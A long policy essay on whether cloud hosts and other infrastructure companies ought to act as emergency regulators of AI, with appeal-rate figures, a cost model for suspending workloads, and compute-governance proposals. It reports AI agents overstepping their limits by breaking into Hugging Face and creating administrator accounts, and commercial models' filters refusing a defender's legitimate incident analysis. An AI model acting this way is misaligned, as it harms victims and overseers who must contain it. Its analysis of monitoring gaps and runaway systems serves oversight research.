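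Nominet, which runs .uk, publishes the number of suspensions it reverses. It suspends domains when the police or another agency reports criminal use, and it notifies the owner. Nominet (2024) lists 19 reversals and 1,193 suspensions, a ratio of 1.6%. Nominet (2025) lists 913 suspensions for the following year. For an earlier year, DIGIT reported that 16 suspensions were reversed after review and one was upheld, a reversal rate of 94%.

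The two percentages look contradictory because one counts every suspension and the other only those that somebody challenged. In *Eldridge*, the Supreme Court faced reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on what was counted, and concluded that such statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair. Nominet's figures have a further weakness as evidence of mistakes. Nominet lifts a suspension once the offending behaviour has stopped and the agency that requested the suspension agrees, so even an innocent owner has to persuade that agency. A reversal may only mean that a guilty owner cleaned up the site.

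Other companies publish less about outcomes. XYZ Registry's *Anti-Abuse Quarterly Report* (2026) records 1,030 requests to lift suspensions in the second quarter, roughly double the 509 in the same quarter a year earlier (*Anti-Abuse Quarterly Report*, 2025), but it doesn't give the number granted. At Identity Digital, which manages more than 470 domain endings, the process chart shows the registrar appealing, not the domain's owner, so an owner may have no appeal if the registrar doesn't file one. Some registrars employ an ombud, a reviewer who took no part in the original decision. According to a paper on ICANN's community site, an ombud's decision can bind the registrar, which makes this better than asking the same team to reconsider.

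Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* says the company generally tells website operators when it removes hosted material and may restore it after hearing from them. Customers may also be able to request a review of other measures, according to its documentation. They have the firmest rights in copyright cases, where Cloudflare restores the material if the customer files a valid counter-notice and the complainant doesn't sue. American copyright law sets this procedure, which helps explain why a customer accused of copying a film can have clearer rights than one accused of running a dangerous machine.

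At the large cloud hosts, a customer's main protection is whatever discussion happens before the suspension. Google Cloud lets the owner of a suspended project appeal, but Google decides the appeal. AWS's exchanges with Parler before its suspension were a hearing of sorts. Afterward, Parler could get an independent review only by suing, and even the preliminary ruling took ten days.

### How quickly should the review come?

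No procedure will get every case right. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that content moderation will always involve error, so we should ask what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of errors to prefer. A host will sometimes leave a dangerous system running if it waits, or shut down a harmless one if it suspends first. Which error is worse depends heavily on how long the harmless system stays down.

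Suppose a compute provider sees signs that a customer's AI workload is about to attack a payment network. The figures in this example are invented. The workload has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause $10 million of harm an hour. If it is harmless, suspending it costs $200,000 an hour. A hearing before suspension would take six hours.

Waiting for the hearing costs 0.05 × $10 million × 6, or $3 million on average. If the provider suspends first and a review takes six hours, the average cost is 0.95 × $200,000 × 6, or $1.14 million. The provider should therefore suspend, even though the workload is probably harmless. But if the review takes 72 hours, suspending first costs an average of $13.68 million, so waiting is much better. The two costs are equal when the review takes about 16 hours.

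| Time until the review decides | Average cost of suspending first | Cheaper choice in this example | Chance of danger at which suspending first becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $1.14 million | Suspend first | 2% |
| 16 hours | $3.04 million | About equal | 5% |
| 24 hours | $4.56 million | Hold the hearing first | 7% |
| 72 hours | $13.68 million | Hold the hearing first | 19% |

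The last column shows why an emergency can justify more action when review is fast. A provider that can correct its mistakes in six hours may act on a 2% suspicion, while one that takes three days needs to be nearly ten times as sure. Here, a good appeal process makes quick action acceptable, although companies sometimes regard appeals as an obstacle to it.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the hearing and the review are accurate, and that suspension stops the harm completely. If copies of the system are already running elsewhere and suspension prevents only half the harm, the review has to finish in about eight hours instead of 16. A hurried review can also be wrong, and if it puts a dangerous workload back online, the harm resumes at $10 million an hour. The provider should therefore give reviewers enough time to read the logs.

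The calculation also assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate. An attack might do most of its damage in the first ten minutes, and a hearing would then come too late to help. If the provider estimates the 5% itself, under pressure, it can choose a number that supports what it already wants to do. The reviewer should examine the estimate as well as the result, because a provider that claims a 5% chance of danger fifty times, with no danger appearing in any of those cases, probably needs a better way of estimating.

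Even when suspending first costs less overall, particular customers bear that cost. In this example, 19 out of 20 suspended customers have done nothing wrong, and each loses more than a million dollars during a six-hour review so that other people are safer. That may be justified, but it is a strong reason to give those customers a quick answer.

### Would an independent board be quick enough?

PIR's use of Forum shows that a company can let outsiders overrule it. Goodman raises a more ambitious possibility, an independent appeals board for infrastructure companies, similar to the Oversight Board that hears appeals against Meta's content decisions. He recognizes that a host hearing appeals internally would be judging its own decision, but he doubts that companies would voluntarily pay for an independent board and give up control over which appeals it hears. For example, a host might send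 the board easy phishing cases but decide an appeal involving its largest customer itself.

Speed is also a problem. Meta's board normally has up to 90 days to decide a case. The expedited procedure it introduced in 2023 still takes from 48 hours to 30 days, and even 48 hours is three times too long in the invented example. A board for emergency suspensions would need technically competent members on call at night, with immediate access to the host's logs. It could decide provisionally within hours whether to restore the service, and leave the harder questions for a slower hearing.

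Critics say such boards concentrate on a few famous cases. In Tech Policy Press' *The Sunday Show a conversation with Evelyn Douek*, Douek said that people will never agree about individual speech decisions, and that regulators should look at the systems companies design before anybody posts anything. The title of a reply to her later work, *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, suggests that she was attacking a view hardly anyone held.

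Douek's advice suits routine suspensions. When a registry suspends thousands of domains a year, checking a random sample will reveal more about its mistakes than a long opinion on one of them. Emergency shutdowns of AI systems should be much rarer and the stakes in each much higher, so each one is worth examining. The board could still ask Douek's questions, such as whether the monitoring tool tends to mistake security tests for attacks. If several hosts shared the board, its members would learn more from asking these questions, and it would be harder for any one host to dismiss a reviewer it disliked.

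### People with no contract and no appeal

All these procedures start with the customer. The pharmacy's patients in the delivery company example can't appeal, because they have no account with the host. McSherry pointed out in Techdirt that many infrastructure companies have no direct relationship with either the speaker or the audience, which makes notice and appeal difficult and makes a takedown much easier and cheaper than a careful analysis. Article 17 of the DSA doesn't solve the problem, since the host owes a statement of reasons only if it knows how to contact the person electronically.

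Bystanders have trouble getting a hearing even when a government makes the decision. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials had decided that a nursing home no longer qualified for public funding, which meant many of its elderly residents would have to move. The residents wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly.

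There are practical reasons for this, since a cloud host's decision could affect millions of people and the host can't hold millions of hearings in an afternoon. But the losses of people who can't take part still count. Suppose in the invented example the customer loses $200,000 an hour and its users together lose another $200,000 an hour. The longest acceptable review then falls from 16 hours to about eight. A provider that considered only its customer's losses would think it had twice as much time as it did.

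People harmed by a system the host leaves running have no appeal either. PIR's and Cloudflare's procedures let customers challenge a restriction, but Article 20 of the DSA also lets people complain when a platform rejects their report of illegal material. A host could similarly let a bank under attack ask the on-call reviewer why the attacking workload was still running.

The customer's appeal is a poor substitute for hearing from the people who lose a service. The delivery company might decide that defending its agent isn't worth the embarrassment and spend two weeks replacing it, while patients keep getting their medicines late. A pharmacy should be able to tell the reviewer what it has lost without proving that the suspension was wrong. The reviewer could then ask for a narrower restriction, such as letting the agent book drivers again while blocking its other connections.

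## The argument that infrastructure companies fill a gap in AI emergencies

Appeals and hearings can make a host's emergency decisions fairer, but they don't explain why the host should be making them. The usual explanation is that somebody has to, and nobody else can do it quickly enough. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI emergency can do serious damage before a court or agency is able to respond.
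2. Infrastructure companies can see the emergency and stop it.
3. No public body has both the legal authority and the practical means to stop it in time.
4. If nobody accountable can act, it is better for a weakly accountable company to act than for nobody to.

If all four premises are true, compute providers should prepare to act as emergency regulators, at least until governments are ready to take over. We can check the premises against two events from the summer of 2026. In June the US government made Anthropic take two of its models offline, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

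### How fast is an AI emergency?

OpenAI says its agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. By comparison, Judge Rothstein took ten days to reach a preliminary ruling on Parler, which is quick for a court. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that certain kinds of AI failure may unfold faster than people can make decisions about them.

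But those 13 hours came after weeks of warning signs, which had begun in May. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff let the test continue despite an alert. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, the program that stored their software packages, and the next day staff found an administrator account that the agents had created. The staff took the system offline, fixed some of its weaknesses and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face four days later.

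An agency that had heard about the June alert would therefore have had two weeks to ask questions, rather than 13 hours. It might still have done nothing, since OpenAI's own staff didn't see how serious the problem was. But a faster court would not have helped, because nobody had brought the problem to one.

Other AI emergencies may be slower. Gruetzemacher's framework also covers societies that gradually become so dependent on AI systems that they can no longer switch them off. This could be a disaster, but legislatures would have years to respond, so it would not justify a cloud host acting immediately. Speed is necessary in a narrower set of cases, such as an attack in progress or a system copying itself to new machines.

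### What a compute provider can see

In 2024, Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for giving compute providers a regulatory role. They compared the providers to banks, which verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and to airlines, which must refuse to board some passengers. They wanted providers to protect AI systems from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what those customers are doing, and enforce the rules against those who break them.

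Heim and colleagues rated closing a customer's account as "highly feasible", and providers already do it. A provider could also slow down the customer's computing. But they said providers could not yet cut off a particular model wherever customers were running it, because recognising the model would mean looking at customers' code or data. If a runaway system had spread from one account to several others, the provider could close the accounts it knew about but would struggle to find the rest.

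Noticing an AI emergency is harder than stopping it. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software used technical measurements from the machines to sort AI jobs by type of model, and was right 95% of the time. They warn against expecting the same result in a commercial data centre, because the researchers behind such experiments mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, since a provider with 10,000 jobs a day would get 500 wrong.

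An AI developer with something to hide could divide its work among several providers, much as money launderers split large payments into small ones to avoid automatic reports. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to adopt common reporting standards. They also want governments to cooperate so that developers can't escape oversight by moving to a country with less of it.

A more basic limitation in emergencies is that knowing the type and size of a customer's job doesn't show whether the model is acting safely. A model helping students with chemistry and one breaking into a bank might use the same chips in much the same way. Newer techniques called confidential computing could let a customer prove something specific about a job, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. But these techniques weren't yet proven in commercial use, and they work only if the customer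 knows what its system is doing and wants to prove it.

None of this is a serious objection to the original proposal, which was mainly about very large customers. The 2023 US executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their example required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They estimated that a run that size would take 90 days on about 60,000 of the best chips then available. A provider can hardly overlook a customer that large, but it could easily miss an agent that needs only one rented server to attack somebody else.

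### Preparing for a loss of control

In a more recent report from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) deal directly with emergencies in which people fail to restrain an autonomous AI system and the consequences may be catastrophic. They found no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold in AI companies' safety frameworks for starting an emergency response. Detection depends on developers testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with little outside checking.

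If developers, who can read a model's output and study its weights, don't agree on what an emergency looks like, a compute provider that sees mostly bills and hardware measurements is unlikely to be better at recognizing one. This weakens the case for letting compute providers decide for themselves. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid containment measures and that governments improve information-sharing, including by tracking computing power. Both recommendations are sensible, and neither requires a cloud company to decide whether there is an emergency.

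They also warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This risk is the strongest reason for involving compute providers early. A runaway system needs processors to run more copies of itself, and the company renting them out may be able to refuse.

Gruetzemacher gives this refusal a place in a wider plan. He restricts his framework to catastrophes, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and sorts the responses into three classes of increasing severity:

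| Severity | If the AI is working against human control | If control was lost by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Denying it computing power, shutting down parts of the network, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, emergency controls on computing power |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries |

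Gruetzemacher calls the measures in the right-hand column circuit-breakers. Engineers or officials design them in advance, they work automatically, and people can reset them quickly, like the trading halts that keep a stock market crash from setting off more selling. He thinks companies and governments could start installing them now without much political difficulty. The measures in the middle column are deliberate steps against an opponent that adapts, and preparing them requires authorisation at the national security level. So the framework that gives most weight to cutting off computing power doesn't leave a cloud company's duty manager to decide how to respond to a hostile AI.

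Even denying an AI computing power is fairly mild compared with other options. Gruetzemacher cites a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer of technical options for stopping a rogue AI worldwide. The options included specialised AI tools, an internet shutdown and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion far above the ground damages electronics below. No cloud company could carry out the last of these.

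Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from eliminating the threat. A hostile AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the restrictions end. A provider that restores a suspended account after a day, following a successful appeal, could therefore restart the emergency even if the customer was honest. Suspensions needn't be permanent, but the reviewer needs technical evidence about the system as well as evidence of the customer's good character.

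However, Gruetzemacher's framework covers only what to do once somebody knows a catastrophe is happening. It leaves out detection and verification, which are likely to be the hardest part for a compute provider.

### Who stopped the attack on Hugging Face

In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were looking for answers to their test. The attack was much smaller than the events Gruetzemacher has in mind, but it shows who noticed an AI system out of control and who responded.

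| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems | |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, removed the attacker, rebuilt affected machines and told law enforcement | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence; OpenAI shut down the agents' message board, removed 22 administrator accounts they had made and blocked the test | Both |
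| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work using the main model's family | OpenAI |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it | OpenAI |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down one more version | OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it with a monitoring system that used AI to separate real threats from routine alerts. OpenAI's alert came only after the intrusion had ended, and was about agents misbehaving in OpenAI's own network.

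In its account of the response, OpenAI doesn't credit Modal or Organization 1, whose services the agents had used, with noticing or stopping anything. OpenAI's research systems also ran partly on a public cloud, and OpenAI mentions no warning from the cloud's owner. These providers may have seen more than OpenAI reported, but nothing in either company's account suggests that an outside host ended the attack.

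They may have had little to see. Relaying an attack through one application needs very little computing power, and an agent that logs in to a storage account with a working password looks much like the account's owner. The model was running on OpenAI's machines as part of an apparently routine test. Monitoring for unusually large jobs, which suits the proposal by Heim and colleagues, would probably have missed the relay, the login and the test.

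Hugging Face is also an infrastructure company, since it hosts other people's models, and it did stop the attack. But it was defending its own machines, as any victim would, and it didn't need authority over anybody else to replace its own passwords. Removing the attacker from its systems also didn't stop the agents at OpenAI, which were gaining administrator access to OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

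The hosts' records were more useful than their vigilance. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later Hugging Face account that reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. Investigators worked from the agent's logs on a code sandbox (an isolated place to run code) used in the attack. Heim and colleagues had argued that good records help investigators trace an incident afterwards. The July evidence supports record-keeping, a much more modest job, better than it supports emergency regulation.

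OpenAI's difficulties also suggest limits to what a compute provider could have done. OpenAI owned the model, knew which tests it was running and had hired outside experts, but still needed nine days after the discovery to find the last version. A provider without that knowledge would probably have had to suspend large parts of OpenAI's research to be sure of stopping the agents. That might have been justified on 11 July, if the provider had known what was happening.

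### When the rules block the defenders

Other companies' safety rules also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its staff wanted an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the attacker had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

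Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines. It said the analysis took hours instead of days and didn't send any stolen passwords outside its systems. It didn't blame the companies for having filters, but advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI afterwards let Hugging Face use its models without the restrictive filters. This was helpful, but Hugging Face needed the access a week earlier. A smaller victim without the hardware to run a large model might have had no good alternative.

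The same mistake could do more damage at the infrastructure layer. People investigating an attack store the attacker's code, run it to see what it does and connect to the servers it used. This may look like the attack itself to a host's automatic monitoring. If a compute provider suspended everyone who appeared to be involved, it could stop the victim's investigation as well as the runaway agent. It would help if providers kept a list of security teams to phone before suspending their accounts, although an agent may also be using a security team's stolen account.

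Infrastructure companies can stop some AI emergencies, but the evidence that they can recognise them is weak. The premise that they fill a gap is much more plausible if someone else, such as a victim, a developer or a government, recognises the emergency first and tells the host which account to suspend.

### What the US government did in June

A month before the Hugging Face attack, the US government had shown that it could get an AI model taken offline in about a day. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its more restricted Mythos model, with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and then with the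 Treasury secretary.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

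The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, whether they lived abroad, lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. It didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but disagreed that a narrow flaw justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

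The government wrote to Anthropic, which disabled two models and left its others running. No cloud company cut Anthropic off, and if Heim and colleagues are right, a compute provider could not have targeted those two models so precisely. Amazon only passed on a warning about a flaw, which it had found by testing the model, as any security researcher might, and not by monitoring what ran on its servers.

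The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rules on Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on its future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

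### A law made for something else

Export controls exist mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology away from hostile countries. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

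Both grounds were legally doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule against every foreign person, though it accepted that the government's concern had some factual basis. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter.

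The procedure was not much better. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. He denied that the decision was based on a phone call and said the government assesses advanced models itself. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

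It is also doubtful that this was an AI emergency, since nobody had publicly shown that Fable was causing serious harm or was about to. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. A person familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have paused access when it learned of the flaw. The government may have had better evidence than it shared, but if so, the public can't judge it.

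Under the seven tests, the letter does better than a host acting on its own judgement in one respect, because a public official signed it and claimed a legal power that a court can examine. On other tests it does about as badly, which shows that an agency can act as arbitrarily as a company. There was no published trigger or expiry date, and the restriction on foreigners was so broad that American users lost the models too.

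The June case also shows why export law is a poor tool for stopping a runaway system. A licence requirement threatens a company with penalties, so it works only if the company is able to do what the government wants. Anthropic could switch off its models, but if a developer had lost control of a copy running on somebody else's servers, a letter telling the developer to get a licence would not stop the copy. The government would need to find whoever ran those servers and have the power to instruct them.

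That considerably weakens the claim that no public body has both the authority and the means to act. The Commerce Department couldn't turn off Fable itself, but it didn't need to, because Anthropic did so under orders. Governments often rely on private companies in this way. Banks freeze accounts when a court tells them to, but that doesn't mean banks should decide whose accounts to freeze. In June, the government lacked a law suited to the job. It may also lack a quick way to find out which host to instruct, and the Hugging Face attack suggests this would be the harder problem.

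### Is acting badly better than not acting?

Sometimes there will still be nobody available to give the order. Suppose a compute provider has clear evidence at 3 a.m. that a customer's agent is attacking hospitals, but the customer doesn't answer and no agency has anyone on duty. It would be absurd for the provider to let the attack continue until agency staff return. The fourth premise is right in that case, and few people who worry about corporate power would disagree.

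The premise is less convincing as a general rule because it offers only two choices. A provider that notices suspicious activity can usually call the customer, warn the apparent victim or block the agent's outside connections without touching the rest of the account. During the Hugging Face attack, an early warning from any of the services involved would have been valuable even if that service had suspended nobody. These steps require much less authority than a shutdown and do less damage if the provider is wrong.

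A shutdown can also be worse than doing nothing. Gruetzemacher warns that the more severe responses would themselves do extreme harm to society, for instance by breaking supply chains that depend on digital systems. A frightened company might well overreact, particularly if it expects more blame for an attack than for an outage. The claim that acting is better than doing nothing has to hold for the particular action, and the company won't always know whether it does.

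Another objection is that a private stopgap, if it works, gives legislatures an excuse to put off building a public emergency service for AI. Such a service is expensive, and politicians who build one can expect blame when it fails. If cloud companies deal with emergencies quietly for a few years, no official will have any experience of stopping an AI system, and the companies can truthfully say that only they know how to do it. Public bodies would then be unable to act, partly because everyone had relied on the companies.

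Relying on companies in emergencies may make governments less likely to prepare, but the evidence for this is thin. RAND found governments unprepared in July 2025, when no cloud company had an established role as an emergency regulator for AI, so governments had neglected the problem even without a private stopgap. A few dramatic private shutdowns might also alarm legislators into acting sooner.

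The American response to the June episode does show how attractive temporary arrangements can be. An executive order President Trump signed that month set up a voluntary framework in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When asked what would happen if a company didn't come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the department had tools to limit their models. He expected more rules on releases eventually, but told another member of Congress that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more security. A government has less reason to write a proper law if it can get its way with a voluntary scheme and occasional threatening letters.

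The objection applies to giving companies a permanent role. A provider that accepts it can still suspend the agent at 3 a.m. to protect the hospitals, and argue the next morning that a public authority should have made the decision. Buchanan and Keohane's warning about duty dumping is also relevant, because if we treat the provider's one good decision as proof that the job belongs to it, nobody will ask who should have the job.

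### A public body that can answer the phone

The alternative is a public body with a crisis mandate. Several governments already have institutes that test advanced AI models, and Anthropic says Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. These institutes have much of the necessary expertise, but testing a model doesn't give them the power to stop it. In the United States, Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for assessing models, while his own bureau issues the letters. In a crisis, someone would have to coordinate the two, and in June senior officials did so in hurried phone calls.

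A legislature could give such an institute the power to order a named developer or compute provider to suspend a particular system for a short time, on grounds set out in law. The institute would need staff on duty at night and current phone numbers for the large providers. None of this is technically unusual. Anthropic, which had just received an improvised order, said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear and fair process based on technical facts.

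An institute could also collect reports from many companies, which no host can do. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had broken into its package system, and by 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI had attacked it. If both had been required to report to the same institute, its staff might have asked OpenAI about the attack that day. OpenAI found the link between the two incidents four days later, and in the meantime its agents had broken into more of its own network. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents, which would let an institute compare companies' reports.

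AI developers may give an institute less access if they know it can use what it learns to shut them down. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, but a company can obey a reporting law and still be unhelpful. Separating the staff who test models from those who issue emergency orders might be better, though it would bring back some of the delay.

An institute could also become a political weapon. Before the June letter, the Trump administration had fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, told federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a supply chain risk. The letter's reasons were too vague to show whether this dispute influenced the decision. A law requiring stated reasons and quick court review would make misuse harder to hide, though no law can prevent it entirely.

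National institutes will have trouble with emergencies that cross borders. European politicians called the June suspension an American "kill switch" because a decision in Washington had taken the models away from users everywhere. Conversely, if a dangerous system were running on American servers, a European institute would need an American counterpart willing to act quickly on its evidence.

Finally, even a well-staffed institute might be too slow for an attack that does most of its damage in minutes. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers offer a partial answer. The institute could approve certain triggers in advance, such as an agent trying to log in to hundreds of outside machines, and require compute providers to suspend any workload that sets one off. The provider would still act within minutes, but it would be carrying out a public decision made calmly months earlier. Providers would then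 need to use their own judgement only in emergencies that nobody had foreseen, and only until the duty officer responded.

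## The argument that an emergency role would entrench corporate power

Even if compute providers acted only on triggers that a public institute had approved, they would still own the machines, employ the people who watch them and make the decisions in emergencies nobody had foreseen. Critics fear that a company with this job would keep it and find other uses for it. Entrenchment means gaining lasting power over customers, rivals or the state from a temporary or limited role. The argument that an emergency role would lead to it has five premises:

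1. A few companies control much of the infrastructure layer.
2. Deciding whether something is an emergency takes a lot of discretion.
3. The companies making that decision gain or lose by it.
4. They will find other uses for monitoring they build for emergencies.
5. Once they have the role, it will be hard to take it away from them.

The argument is against a standing role, not against stopping a single attack when nobody else can. Its premises depend on each other. For example, a company's discretion matters less if its customers can easily go elsewhere, and its financial interests matter less if it has little discretion.

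### Three companies with about 61% of the market

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives estimates from Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure.

| Company | Share, third quarter of 2025 | Share, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
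| SpaceX, including xAI | Outside the top ten | 3% |
| Anthropic | Outside the top ten | 2% |

The three largest cloud companies hold about 61% of the market. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), their combined share had risen from 61% to 63% over the previous two years, so the latest figure roughly reverses that rise. Their combined sales are still growing, though. Total spending on the cloud grew by 55% in a year, to $168 billion for the quarter, and AWS's sales rose by 39% even though it lost three points of market share.

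Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives a monopoly a score of 10,000. Synergy's 2026 figures give the cloud market a score of roughly 1,360, and the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated only above 1,800. Calling the cloud a monopoly is therefore an exaggeration, and some companies now in the top ten were outside it a year ago.

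But these figures cover everything from payroll systems to chatbots. AI services make up only about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and Synergy's overall shares don't show who supplies that third. A developer that needs tens of thousands of chips has much less choice than a small company that needs one server, although specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius are growing quickly.

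Separate companies can also act together. Suppose AWS, Microsoft and Google shared a list of customers they had suspended for dangerous AI activity. A customer on the list would lose access to about three-fifths of the cloud market, even though the three companies still competed for other customers. An emergency role would give them a good reason to keep such a list, because a runaway system might move between hosts.

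Market share can also understate how much people depend on a company. One blogger estimates in *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* (2026) that Cloudflare sits in front of more than 20% of the web. A personal blog is weak evidence for that figure, but even half of it would be a large share for a company that isn't among the cloud providers Haranas names. Cloudflare is missing partly because Synergy counts rented computing, not content delivery.

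Cloudflare (2025) reported an outage on 18 November 2025 that affected many of its services. The cause was a bug in the software that generated a file for its bot management system, which tells automated visitors apart from people. Cloudflare would presumably use the same kind of system to block a runaway AI agent. The outage shows how far a mistake can spread when many sites rely on one company. It doesn't show that Cloudflare would abuse its position, since nobody had decided to take any website offline. If anything, an outage gives customers a reason to find a second supplier.

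### Discretion outside emergencies

Infrastructure companies have no long record of declaring AI emergencies, so evidence about how they would use their discretion must come from other decisions. Three recent decisions involved safety, money and politics in different proportions, and it was easier in some cases than in others for outsiders to tell which had mattered.

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare announced new rules for automated visitors to its customers' websites. Its *Your site, your rules* (2026) divides these visitors into search crawlers, which index pages, training crawlers, which collect material for AI models, and agents, which fetch pages at a user's request. From 15 September, new domains would by default allow search crawlers but block the other two on pages with advertisements. Free accounts would switch to the same settings unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare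 will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (2026). A crawler that serves two of these purposes is blocked if a site blocks either one. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026) lists Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot among the crawlers that a site would block if it blocked training.

This was clearly a mainly commercial decision. An advertisement shows that a page earns money, but it doesn't show that an agent visiting the page is dangerous. Cloudflare was fairly open about its motive. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, talked about commercial opportunities for website owners, and the company introduced a scheme to pay them when their content appears in chatbots' answers. Engadget thought the indirect target was Google, which uses one crawler for both search and AI. Helping publishers get paid isn't sinister, and site owners can change the setting.

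Still, Cloudflare itself drew the line between a search crawler and an agent, and its default settings can change what AI agents can read on a very large number of websites. The same controls would be useful in an emergency. But if Cloudflare blocked all agents for a weekend and cited an attack, outsiders would need evidence of the attack to distinguish the block from one imposed during a payment dispute with Google.

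OpenAI's decision about Cursor is much harder to interpret. Cursor is a coding tool that offers AI models from several developers, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. OpenAI supplies Cursor with models, not servers, but like a host, it could cut off its customer. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* to end Cursor's access on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed. It would not provide future models in the meantime.

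OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also mentioned a "new level of accountability" for how people used Astra, its upcoming model. It had to decide fairly soon whether to cancel its contract with Cursor, because it could do so only for a limited time after Cursor changed hands.

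These are reasonable grounds for caution, but OpenAI had other possible motives. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) recounts the long feud between OpenAI and Musk, who had sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business and lost in May. OpenAI also has its own coding product, Codex, which it recommended as one way for Cursor's users to keep using its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

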